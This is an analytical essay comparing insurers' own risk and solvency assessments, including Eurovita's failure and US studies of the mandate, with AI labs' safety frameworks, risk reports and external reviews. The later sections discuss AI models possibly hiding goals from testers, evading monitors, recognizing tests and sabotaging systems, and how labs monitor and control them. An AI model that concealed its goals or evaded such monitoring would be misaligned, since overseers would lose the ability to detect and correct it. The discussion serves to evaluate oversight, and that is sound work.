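These figures also show how a stress test can mislead. At the end of 2020, Eurovita had 738 − 428 = 310 million more than its SCR. A simple reverse stress test would have concluded that only a loss above 310 million could cause a breach. By September 2022 it had lost 294 million, which would have left a ratio of

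444 ÷ 428 ≈ 104%

if the SCR had stayed the same. But the SCR had risen by 71 million, and Eurovita was in breach. This is why EIOPA's pandemic statement told insurers to recalculate the requirement as well as the capital.

### What the supervisor did

In autumn 2022, IVASS, the Italian insurance supervisor, pressed the owner to add at least €200 million of capital, which would have raised the ratio to about 129% on the September figures. A last attempt to sell the company failed when interest rates moved again and more customers cashed in their policies. A commissioner then took over, and customers temporarily could not withdraw their savings. Five large insurers set up a new company to take on the policies, and the banks that had sold most of them agreed to finance withdrawals so that the new company would not have to sell bonds at a loss.

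In *Intervento del Presidente dell'IVASS*, Signorini (2023) called the Eurovita affair entirely new for Italy and said that the supervisory authorities had done their part at every stage. Signorini was president of IVASS, so he was judging his own institution's work. Milan prosecutors opened an inquiry into alleged false accounting, though no individuals were under investigation at the time, according to Insurance Journal's *Italy Prosecutors Probe False Accounting Allegations Related to Insurer Eurovita* (2023). IVASS later imposed sanctions on Eurovita and its managers, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *By Ivass penalties doubled to EUR 14 million in 2024* (2025).

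The IMF's *Technical Note on Selected Issues in Insurance Supervision and Regulation* (2026) concludes that Italy managed the failure effectively, but recommends an independent review of the case within two years to identify lessons for supervisors. It finds that IVASS's supervision is high quality, though IVASS is short of staff for inspections. It also recommends giving IVASS the power to place insurers under extraordinary administration and wind them up.

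### What Eurovita's ORSA reports could settle

The Milliman slides do not cover what Eurovita wrote in its ORSA reports, which are confidential. Without them, outsiders can't tell which part of the system failed:

- The assessment may have missed the danger, for example by using the same unrealistic assumption about withdrawals as the main accounts. Insurers would then need better scenarios and independent checks of their assumptions.
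- Staff may have found the danger but described it too mildly for the board to act, in which case the cost of candour would be the problem.
- The board may have understood the danger but been unable to get money from the owner. A better report would not have helped much.
- IVASS may have received a clear warning and acted too late, which would point to weak review rather than weak self-assessment.

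The slides' account of the owner's shortage of cash fits the third explanation best, but it comes from one consultancy and does not exclude the others. Independent reviewers with access to the reports could learn more, especially if they also read those of insurers that survived. The same rise in interest rates hit the whole Italian life sector, where withdrawals at their peak equalled nearly 90% of premiums, yet Italian insurers as a group still have healthy solvency ratios, according to the IMF. If the survivors' reports from 2020 and 2021 contained clearly harsher tests of withdrawals, the ORSA may have helped them prepare. If their tests were as mild as Eurovita's, their survival probably owed more to stronger capital, different products or richer owners.

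Even a thorough study of failures would miss the ORSA's successes. An insurer that raised capital in 2020 because it had identified rising rates as a risk in its own assessment would probably still be in business, so nobody would have reason to investigate it.

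## What statistical studies say the requirement changed

Statistical studies compare many insurers that had to do an ORSA with others that did not, so they can count the insurers that the ORSA may have saved as well as those that failed. The United States suits this comparison because its requirement took effect at different times in different states and exempted most small insurers.

### How the staggered rollout allows a comparison

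Six states passed the NAIC's model act in 2013, 13 in 2014, 15 in 2015 and 5 in 2016. The NAIC then made the law a condition for accrediting state insurance departments, and 10 more states adopted it in 2017. An insurer files its report with its lead state, usually where it has its headquarters. Two similar insurers could therefore become subject to the requirement several years apart. Many insurers with less than $500 million in annual premiums never became subject to it.

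Researchers can use these differences in a method called difference-in-differences. They measure how much an outcome changed at the insurers that came under the law, then subtract the change over the same period at insurers that did not. The change in the second group is a rough estimate of what would have happened to the first group without the law. The method assumes that the gap between the two groups would have stayed the same without the law, but the groups don't have to start out alike.

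*Can Enhanced Risk Information Increase Misconduct?* (Hills, Hribar and Krupa, 2025) applied this method to 139 publicly traded American insurers from 2007 to 2019. It looked at penalties that state regulators imposed on insurers for breaking the rules on pricing, selling and paying out on policies. The data came from Violation Tracker, a database run by the research group Good Jobs First. The table shows how often an insurer had at least one such violation in a given year.

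| | Before the requirement | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers that the ORSA covered | 31.2% | 43.4% | +12.2 points |
| Exempt insurers | 2.8% | 2.0% | −0.8 points |

The difference between the two changes is

12.2 − (−0.8) = 13.0 percentage points.

This raw figure could partly reflect other things, such as covered insurers growing faster and so having more customers who could be mistreated. Hills and colleagues therefore adjusted for each insurer's size, growth, profitability and other characteristics, for lasting differences between insurers, and for events that affected all insurers in the same year. They compared each year's newly covered insurers with exempt ones and with those whose states had not yet adopted the requirement. They left already covered insurers out of the comparison group because violations at those firms might still have been rising, which would have skewed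 the comparison.

### Violations rose after the mandate

After these adjustments, the requirement was associated with a rise of 6.5 percentage points in the likelihood that a covered insurer would have a violation in a typical year. The earlier rate was 31%, so this is an increase of about a fifth. A measure of the number of violations also rose, by roughly 10%.

The rise became statistically significant about two years after a state passed its law, and it lasted for more than five years. It was also concentrated in certain firms. The likelihood rose by 11.3 points at complex insurers, which Hills and colleagues identified by the file size of their annual reports, and by 10.7 points at insurers that already had violations on their record. They found no significant effect at simpler insurers or at those with clean records. (The paper's tables give slightly lower figures than its text in places,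 such as 6.4 points for the main estimate.)

The database contains 2,087 insurance violations for these companies. Most of the penalties were small, with a median of $15,000, but a few very large ones raised the average to about $583,000. In 2010, for example, New York fined UnitedHealth $5.05 million and ordered it to refund $114.5 million to customers it had overcharged. More typically, Washington State fined Progressive $30,000 in 2011 for miscalculating salvage claims.

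### Why better information might encourage misconduct

An insurer can profit from treating customers badly. If it delays a claim, it can keep the money invested for longer, and a customer tired of waiting may accept less. The cost is uncertain because it includes possible lawsuits, bad publicity and political attention as well as any fine. Hills and colleagues argue that managers used to overestimate this cost, and that the ORSA made them work it out.

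Suppose that paying claims slowly would earn an insurer $100,000 a year. Its managers vaguely fear that the consequences would cost $200,000, so they pay on time. They then assess the risk properly and arrive at an expected fine of $15,000 and other expected costs of $45,000. Slow payment now looks worth

$100,000 − $15,000 − $45,000 = $40,000.

The managers have become better informed, and their customers are worse off.

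Hills and colleagues reproduce part of one insurer's 2014 risk report, prepared to comply with the ORSA. The insurer rated its regulatory risk as medium in likelihood but low in impact. So at least one insurer had written down the kind of judgement the explanation depends on. This is only one company, though, and the rating doesn't show that anyone there decided to break a rule.

The pattern across firms also fits this explanation. Managers of a complex insurer probably had more to learn from a company-wide assessment, and an insurer with past violations was more likely to have opportunities for profitable misconduct. Only insurance violations increased, not breaches of workplace safety, environmental and similar rules, which rarely help an insurer make money.

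### Whether regulators simply caught more

The database contains only violations that a regulator detected and penalized. If the ORSA had helped regulators catch more misconduct, recorded violations would have risen even if insurers behaved no worse.

To test this, Hills and colleagues compared each insurer's lead state, the only state where it files its report, with other states. If the report helped regulators find violations, the increase should be concentrated in the lead state. The likelihood of a violation rose by 2.7 points in the lead state, which could easily be chance, and by 5.3 points in other states, which was statistically significant. Hills and colleagues conclude that better detection does not explain the increase.

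That conclusion is too strong. According to a footnote in the paper, the two increases are not statistically different. The comparison is also lopsided, because the first figure comes from a single state and the second from all the others combined. A rise of 2.7 points is fairly large for one state, although insurers often do much of their business in their lead state. Other states' regulators can also obtain the report under the act's confidentiality rules.

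The content of the reports is a better argument against detection. Regulators had complained that some insurers described a major risk in three words, and an examiner is unlikely to discover a mishandled car insurance claim from a document like that. Even a good ORSA report covers solvency and broad categories of risk rather than individual customers' complaints.

But state insurance departments may have started examining large companies more strictly in the same years for unrelated reasons, and so caught more violations. Safety and environmental violations didn't increase, but that doesn't rule this out, because other agencies generally enforce those rules. The ORSA may also have led insurers to keep better internal records, which would have made violations easier for examiners to find.

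Hills and colleagues considered whether detected violations rose because executives had started reporting their own companies' violations. They reason that this would have caused a brief rise, then a decline as the companies corrected their behaviour, but the rise persisted. This makes a one-time clean-up unlikely, although a permanent improvement in record-keeping would produce a permanent rise in detected violations.

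They also found that violations became less damaging to an insurer's market value after the mandate, and they interpret this as managers choosing cheaper kinds of misconduct. It could equally mean that regulators had begun to catch trivial violations more often. A study of customer complaints, or of how long insurers took to pay claims, could help separate the two explanations because neither measure depends on a regulator imposing a penalty.

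### Weaknesses in the comparison

The exempt insurers are a poor match for the covered ones. Before the requirement, they had a violation in only about 3% of years, compared with 31% for covered insurers. Anything that affected only large companies in those years would therefore look like an effect of the ORSA. The exemption was also negotiated rather than assigned at random. NAMIC says in *Own Risk Solvency Assessment (ORSA)* that it strongly advocated the size threshold.

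Comparing large insurers in early and late states avoids this problem, but the rollout was less staggered than the dates of the laws suggest. The first report was due by the end of 2015 in most adopting states, and by the end of 2016 or 2017 in the rest, according to the NAIC (2023). An insurer in a state that passed its law in 2013 may therefore have done its first full assessment in the same year as one in a state that acted in 2015. Hills and colleagues date the effect from the law, but if managers learned from doing the assessment, it would be useful to see whether violations followed the filing dates more closely than the dates of the laws.

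The dates of the violations are also uncertain. A regulator may penalize conduct from several years earlier, so some penalties in the second year after a law passed could have been for things the insurer did before the law passed.

Two checks support the study's result. The gap between covered and uncovered insurers was fairly stable before the laws, as the method requires. The result would also hold if the two groups had later drifted apart for unrelated reasons, as long as the drift was no larger than the biggest one before the laws. Some errors in the data would tend to make the estimated effect smaller. For instance, the study counts any company with at least $500 million in revenue as covered, including groups that the model act would exempt, such as one with two insurers writing $400 million each.

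The study gives fairly good evidence that recorded violations rose at large, publicly traded insurers relative to other insurers. The evidence is weaker that the ORSA caused the rise, and weaker still that it did so because managers learned from it how little misconduct costs. The study also excludes mutual insurers, which belong to their policyholders and may have less reason to mistreat them.

### Less aggressive tax planning

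The same state laws seem to have made insurers more cautious about tax. In *Do Enterprise Risk Assessments Affect Tax Aggressiveness?*, Krupa (2024) found that insurers significantly reduced their tax aggressiveness after the mandate. An aggressive tax position saves money but carries risks beyond the tax bill, such as damage to reputation. A tax department may know the tax code well but have little idea how customers or politicians would react. Krupa concludes that the assessment taught managers about costs they had underestimated.

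Suppose a tax arrangement saves an insurer $1 million, and its accountants put the expected cost of a dispute with the tax authorities at $300,000. The arrangement looks worth $700,000. If a company-wide assessment adds $900,000 for expected damage to its reputation, the arrangement has an expected loss of $200,000, and the insurer drops it.

Both studies therefore suggest that managers learned from the assessment. They had apparently been too relaxed about aggressive tax planning and too worried about penalties for mistreating customers. It is plausible that they made both mistakes, but the learning explanation is hard to disprove because it can account for either a rise or a fall in any risky activity. A stricter test would record what managers believed about a cost before their first assessment, then use that to predict which way their behaviour would change. Insurers' internal risk ratings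 from before and after the mandate might allow this, if insurers were willing to share them.

The tax result suggests that at least some insurers used the ORSA rather than treating it as box-ticking, because an assessment that nobody used would not have changed how much tax risk insurers took. However, the result is an average, so other insurers may have ignored the exercise.

### What investors expected, and whether risk fell

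Investors had formed a view of the requirement before any state adopted it. Eastman and Xu (2021), in *Market reactions to enterprise risk management adoption, incorporation by rating agencies*, measured the abnormal returns on insurers' shares on important dates in the NAIC's work on the model act. An abnormal return is the part of a price change that the wider market's movement doesn't explain. If an insurer's shares normally move in line with the market, but rise by 1.5% on a day when the market rises by 1%, the abnormal return is 0.5%.

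On key dates after November 2011, when the act had become likely to pass, insurers that already practised ERM had positive abnormal returns and those that didn't had negative ones. The first version of the study, *Market Reactions to Enterprise Risk Management Adoption* (Eastman and Xu, 2015), reports that both groups had lost value on some earlier dates, while regulators were still debating the wording. Eastman and Xu attribute those losses to uncertainty about what the act would require.

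These reactions suggest that investors expected the act to matter, but not necessarily to make insurers safer. An insurer without ERM was about to pay for a new system, which alone could explain why its shares fell. One that already had ERM faced little extra expense and may have gained because its competitors' costs were about to rise. Share prices in 2011 and 2012 also can't show how insurers behaved once the requirement took effect.

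Hills and colleagues later found that the standard deviation of an insurer's monthly share returns fell by one percentage point on average after the mandate, for example from 8% to 7%. Standard deviation is a common measure of how much a share's price swings. The fall suggests investors saw the typical covered insurer as less risky, or at least that its results had become steadier.

The decline began around the time each state passed its law. In the states that acted first, it began before insurers had to file a report. Insurers may have improved their risk management in advance, but something else could also have made large insurers' shares less volatile in those years.

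Share price volatility is also an imperfect guide to whether an insurer can pay its claims. The coastal insurer from the earlier example could have steady profits and a steady share price for years while building up enough exposure to a single storm to threaten its survival. The ORSA is supposed to help most with rare losses like this, and a few quiet years of share prices provide little evidence about them.

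The two results may be connected. The number of violations rose mainly at insurers whose volatility had fallen, although the difference between these insurers and the rest in the likelihood of a violation could easily be due to chance. Hills and colleagues suggest that some managers who gave up risky business looked for profit elsewhere. For example, an insurer might learn from its assessment that it has too much exposure to hurricanes, buy more reinsurance, and then try to recover the expense by being tougher on claims.

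### Why voluntary risk management is a poor guide

A much larger body of research covers ERM that firms adopted by choice. Fung (2024), in *Does Enterprise Risk Management Enhance Insurers' Resilience?*, for example, studied how 413 publicly traded insurers in 62 jurisdictions performed from 2017 to 2022. Fung gave each insurer one point for each of six features described in its annual statements:

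- a chief risk officer
- a risk committee
- risk assessments at least twice a year
- reports to the board at least twice a year
- assessments of both business units and the whole firm
- both qualitative and quantitative methods

The median score was 2, and Fung classified insurers that scored higher as having sophisticated systems. In a country where the pandemic was of average severity, return on equity (annual profit as a percentage of shareholders' capital) fell by 1.4 percentage points at these insurers and by 2.1 points at the others. Fung concludes that sophisticated ERM significantly reduced the decline.

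The figures don't support that conclusion very well. Fung shows that the pandemic reduced returns in each group, but doesn't test whether the gap between the groups could be chance. The published results allow a rough check. The estimated effect of each unit of pandemic severity was −0.219 for the less sophisticated insurers and −0.149 for the others, with standard errors of about 0.065 and 0.054. If the two estimates are independent, the gap divided by its own standard error is

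(0.219 − 0.149) ÷ √(0.065² + 0.054²) ≈ 0.8.

Researchers usually want a value of about 2 before they treat a difference as real. The better-scoring insurers were also much larger, typically with about eight times the assets of the others. Fung adjusted for size within each group, but large insurers may differ in other ways that helped them in a pandemic. The score also mostly records whether certain structures exist, and Edelman's work on employers suggests that this is weak evidence that anyone uses them.

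Even a flawless study of voluntary ERM would not show the effect of requiring it. For example, ten insurers might each be able to buy an ERM system for 1 million. Five expect it to save them 3 million, so they buy it. The other five expect it to save them only 0.5 million, so they don't. If they are all right, a study of the buyers will find an average gain of 2 million. But a law requiring ERM will change nothing for the buyers and will cost each of the other five a net 0.5 million.

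The error can go the other way. Managers who care mainly about this year's profit may refuse a system that would save their company from failure in ten years. A mandate could help those firms most, but their managers could also respond to it by producing an impressive document and changing nothing else.

Research on voluntary ERM is divided. In their 2015 draft, Eastman and Xu list five studies that used the same measure of company value. Three found that ERM increased it, one found no improvement over traditional risk management, and one found a decrease. Research on tax gives another reason for caution. Beasley, Goldman and colleagues (2020) found that companies whose boards oversee risk more strongly tend to have lower tax burdens. Krupa found that mandated assessments made insurers less aggressive about tax, which would normally mean paying more. The two studies don't contradict each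 other, because they cover different companies and measures, but a regulator who relied on the first could easily have predicted the wrong effect for mandated assessments.

### Risk to the firm and harm to others

It is easy to ask whether the ORSA "worked" without saying for whom. The studies of the mandate bear on three separate questions.

| Question | Evidence from the mandate | Likely answer |
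|---|---|---|
| Did insurers' behaviour change? | More recorded violations and less aggressive tax planning | Probably, at large publicly traded insurers |
| Did risk to the insurer fall? | Less volatile share prices | Perhaps, but the studies don't measure insolvency or capital |
| Did harm to others fall? | More penalties for mistreating customers, but less aggressive tax planning | Apparently not for customers, though the public may have collected more tax |

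An insurer's assessment of its own risks includes harm to customers only as far as the insurer expects to pay for it. If mistreating customers costs them $500,000 and the insurer $60,000, only the $60,000 enters the assessment. A more accurate assessment will help the insurer make better decisions for itself, but it will protect customers only if the insurer's own cost is high enough. This matters for AI labs too, because much of the harm their models could do would fall on outsiders.

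The interests of insurers and customers overlap because policyholders also lose money if the insurer fails. A customer could therefore be more certain of being paid but wait longer for the money.

If Hills and colleagues are right about the cause, regulators could respond by raising the expected fine for misconduct. In the earlier example, slow payment earned the insurer $100,000 and cost it $60,000, including an expected fine of $15,000. Raising the expected fine to $60,000 would bring the total cost to $105,000, and a well-informed insurer would then pay its claims on time. Hills and colleagues note that American laws often limit regulators' ability to match fines to the scale of the misconduct, so this might require new legislation.

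Whether the ORSA prevents insolvencies is the most important of these questions for a solvency regulator, and it is very hard to answer statistically because insurers rarely fail. The sample in the misconduct study contains about 350 years of data from covered insurers after the requirement began (28% of 1,254). If one insurer in 200 fails each year, the level of risk that the EU's capital requirement is meant to allow, the expected number of failures is

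350 × 0.005 ≈ 1.8.

If the ORSA had halved the risk, the expected number of failures would be 0.9. Nobody could distinguish that from no effect, since one failure or none could easily occur in either case.

A study of every insurer that files a report would have more data. At about 300 reports a year, ten years would provide roughly 3,000 observations and, at the same rate of failure, about 15 insolvencies, although some reports cover whole groups. Researchers could also study warning signs that are more common than failure, such as a sharp fall in capital or a regulator's order to raise more. Comparing insurers just above the $500 million premium threshold with those just below it would be fairer than comparing very large insurers with small ones, provided that insurers weren't deliberately keeping their premiums below the threshold.

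## What AI labs write about their own risks and who checks it

Only a handful of companies build frontier AI models, too few for the kind of statistical comparison researchers have made of insurers. Outsiders therefore have to judge the labs' self-assessments mostly by reading them and finding out who else reads them.

An AI lab's safety framework resembles the written policy that a European insurer keeps on how it performs its ORSA. A risk report applies the framework to actual models, much as an ORSA report applies the insurer's policy to this year's business. With each new model, many labs also publish a system card, which describes how they tested the model and often serves part of the same purpose as a risk report.

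### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, that version committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that approach. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful lab paused while others continued, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace. Insurance supervisors largely avoid this problem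 because the SCR binds every competitor in the market at once.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, but it has not yet matched their protections. Critics objected to the loss of the broader commitment.

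The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has four capability thresholds, each with a plan for the company:

- **Known weapons.** A model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic will maintain or improve its existing protections, which include filters on dangerous requests and measures against theft of the model.
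- **New weapons.** A model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Anthropic will extend its protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the likeliest threats.
- **Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings.** A model with access to sensitive systems could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic will describe the model's abilities, its own monitoring and the remaining risk in its Risk Reports.
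- **Automated research.** AI could do, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams. Anthropic will attempt ambitious security projects, record and monitor all critical AI development, and test its models and safeguards more thoroughly.

The policy has changed often. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

| Version | Effective date in 2026 | Main changes |
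|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February | Introduced Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and separated company plans from industry recommendations |
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarified the automated research threshold, and stated that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Redefined the threshold for new weapons, and revised the rules on updates about single models |
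| 3.4 | 8 July | Redefined the automated research threshold, let reports describe the situation up to 30 days before publication, and narrowed the group of staff who must receive the full text |

### A threshold that is hard to define

Anthropic considers the automated research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress doubles in pace, automation plausibly explains much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

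Doubling the pace means making two years of normal progress in one. Because improvements multiply, this is a bigger jump than it sounds. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, for a combined improvement of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years in one would bring

9 × 9 = 81 times.

The July revision dealt with a harder case, in which progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI tools, but the tools bring it back to normal. AI is then doubling the pace of research, but progress is no faster than it used to be. Anthropic decided that this does not meet the threshold, because such a trend could well continue without accelerating. The reasoning is sensible, but the change took effect only a week before the date the next Risk Report covered. An insurer can also revise its own methods shortly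 before an assessment, but it can't rewrite the standard formula.

### What a Risk Report has to cover

Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, more often than most insurers file an ORSA report. Each report covers every publicly available model as of a chosen date. It also covers models that Anthropic uses only internally if they pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports. The report automatically includes any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

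For each threat, Anthropic has to present its evidence, describe its safeguards and how well they work, and assess the remaining risk. It must discuss whether it has crossed a threshold and explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks. The report should also cover noteworthy departures from the safeguards in the previous report, missed Roadmap goals, and decisions to use powerful models internally between reports. Few published ORSA rules so explicitly require a firm to revisit its earlier statements.

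Anthropic must publish a separate analysis, without waiting for its next report, when it releases a significantly more capable model. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly.

Anthropic's experts draft the report and collect internal criticism. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. The board of directors normally receives the report only after that decision. Under the insurance standard, an insurer's board shares responsibility for the assessment from the start, although supervisors often found that boards did little with it.

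Anthropic needs its board's explicit approval when it relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger other labs' models already pose. It must then also analyse its competitors and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

An American insurer that expects to run short of capital has to describe how it will respond. The Frontier Safety Roadmap serves a similar purpose by listing improvements that Anthropic wants to make to its safeguards, with target dates. Anthropic describes them as public goals that it will grade itself on, not as hard commitments.

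Anthropic wanted an internal method that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with bounties it ran between April and September.

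Anthropic delayed or dropped other goals. In May, it postponed the first phase of its experimental security projects from 15 May to 30 September so staff could work on more ordinary security improvements. It also decided not to set a new goal for data retention, saying that other internal processes would provide enough pressure. Both explanations are plausible, and readers can at least see that the goals changed, which outsiders cannot do with insurers' confidential reports.

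The Roadmap's timing depended on Anthropic's forecast that its systems might automate or dramatically accelerate research as soon as early 2027. The company expected to have met most of its goals by then. The May version set a deadline of 1 January 2027 for both comprehensive monitoring of Anthropic's own AI development and fully automated investigation of attacks. The company announced that it had met the research threshold on 10 November 2026, 52 days before that deadline.

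### How the August report argued one risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of 15 July. The most capable was Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The report also discusses automated research.

Anthropic begins by warning that if AI speeds up AI research enough, every other threat could arrive before people have prepared for it. The company then has to show that neither part of its threshold is met.

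The first part covers whether models could replace researchers. Anthropic gave Model 2 tasks from its own research, and the model succeeded on 62.8% of them, about eight points more than an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Human researchers succeeded on 85%, according to 新智元's *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026), a Chinese article about the report. Anthropic concluded that its models had not yet replaced its researchers, especially the more senior ones.

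The second part is about pace. Claude, Anthropic's family of models, was already writing the great majority of the code added to the company's products. But leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2", according to the report, which Zinner (2026) quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Anthropic was fairly confident that the faster progress of 2025 had come from causes other than AI, but it believed that AI had since become a key factor in keeping up the pace.

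According to Webull, Anthropic was less confident in these findings than it had been in earlier reports because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further improvements. It still concluded that the models did not meet the threshold and that the overall risk from automated research was low.

This is a real argument, with evidence that could have pointed the other way. Its weak point is the phrase "less than a factor of 2", which covers both 1.1 and 1.99. The evaluation organization METR saw the private version and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97, according to Zinner. In Anthropic's example of a ninefold normal year, that would mean an improvement of

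9^1.97 ≈ 76 times,

compared with 81 times at the threshold. An EU insurer with a solvency ratio of 101% can also truthfully report that it complies, but its supervisor will see the 101%.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

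Anthropic changed its verdict within three months. In a stock market filing on 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the system card covers a single model, while the filing covers the direction of research. Relying on forecasts lets a lab act before harm occurs, but Zinner notes that the public can't see enough of the forecasts to assess them.

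Later that month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). An assessment ought to influence this kind of decision, but the dates alone don't prove that it did.

### An argument built in layers

The report's argument about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, is longer and has eight claims. Anthropic argues that its models are probably not very good at acting covertly, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment. It also argues that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm even if some of these claims were wrong.

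Layers like these can make a small risk much smaller. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 2% chance of severe hidden misalignment and a 40% chance that the safeguards fail to contain it. The combined risk is

0.02 × 0.4 = 0.8%.

But the multiplication assumes that the 40% failure rate still holds when the model is misaligned. A model that can hide its goals from testers may also be better at evading monitors, so the rate could be much higher. Insurers face the same difficulty when they estimate how much of their saving from diversification would remain in a crisis.

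In its report, Anthropic acknowledges several ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the argument, which has no obvious parallel in insurance. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. It also disclosed in the report that filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026).

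### Who reviews Anthropic's reports

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees, to help hold the company to its public mission. The trust receives regular briefings and the finished Risk Reports, and the board must consult it before changing the policy. When a marginal argument plays a major role in a decision, the trust and the board must both approve the report. Since April, the trust can also demand an external review of any Risk Report. These powers make it the closest thing to a supervisor inside Anthropic, but it is part of the company's own governance and can't impose fines.

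Without such a demand, an external review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses the automated research threshold, and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would need to judge the conclusions. Anthropic's leaders decide whether the model crosses the threshold. Either they or the trust can decide that the public version leaves out too much.

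The November announcement leaves it unclear whether the first condition now holds. Anthropic met the threshold based on its expected progress, but the external review rule refers to a model that crosses it. The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027, six months after the last, and should show how Anthropic interprets the rule.

In a compulsory review, the reviewers receive an almost unredacted report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment publicly. They must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust has to approve them. They may criticize anything as long as they don't reveal confidential information. But they see the report only after the chief executive has approved it, so their comments are more likely to affect the next decision than the current one.

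METR's reviews of the August report show why the terms of a review matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR had much wider access for its November work on automated research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that material had been redacted. The reviews appeared about ten and twelve weeks after the Risk Report, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 within days of the second.

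Staff are another check, because at least 200 employees must receive the complete report and any of them can anonymously flag a suspected breach. Roughly once a year, Anthropic also has to hire an outside firm to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That review doesn't cover whether the procedures made anything safer, so it has the same limitation that Power identified in the audit trails of banks and insurers.

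### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create unprecedented ones. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development, because the model could be dangerous even before release.

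OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's abilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders then decide, and a board committee oversees them. Like Anthropic, OpenAI worries about competitors, and it reserves the right to relax its requirements if another lab releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The levels cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and the framework also takes a more exploratory approach to misalignment. Google DeepMind runs tests meant to detect when a model is approaching a level. When a model reaches one, the company must protect it against theft and, before general release, make a reasoned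 case that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The three labs define dangerous acceleration of AI research quite differently.

| Lab | When faster research crosses the threshold | Safeguards tied to it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Progress doubles, probably because of automation | Security projects, comprehensive monitoring and more systematic testing |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | For Critical, a major model improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
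| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI use makes progress substantially faster than in the past | Strong protection against theft, and a safety case before large-scale internal use |

A lab whose research ran at three times its old pace could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's Critical one. It would also meet OpenAI's if it had an AI that outperformed human research scientists, which is OpenAI's alternative test. Insurers' own capital estimates are also hard to compare, but supervisors have the SCR as a common figure alongside them, while the labs have no equivalent.

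### What the law requires

GovAI notes that frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. The laws did not make the original documents binding word for word. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and deals with legal duties separately. It tested its Mythos 5 model against both that policy and its Frontier Compliance Framework.

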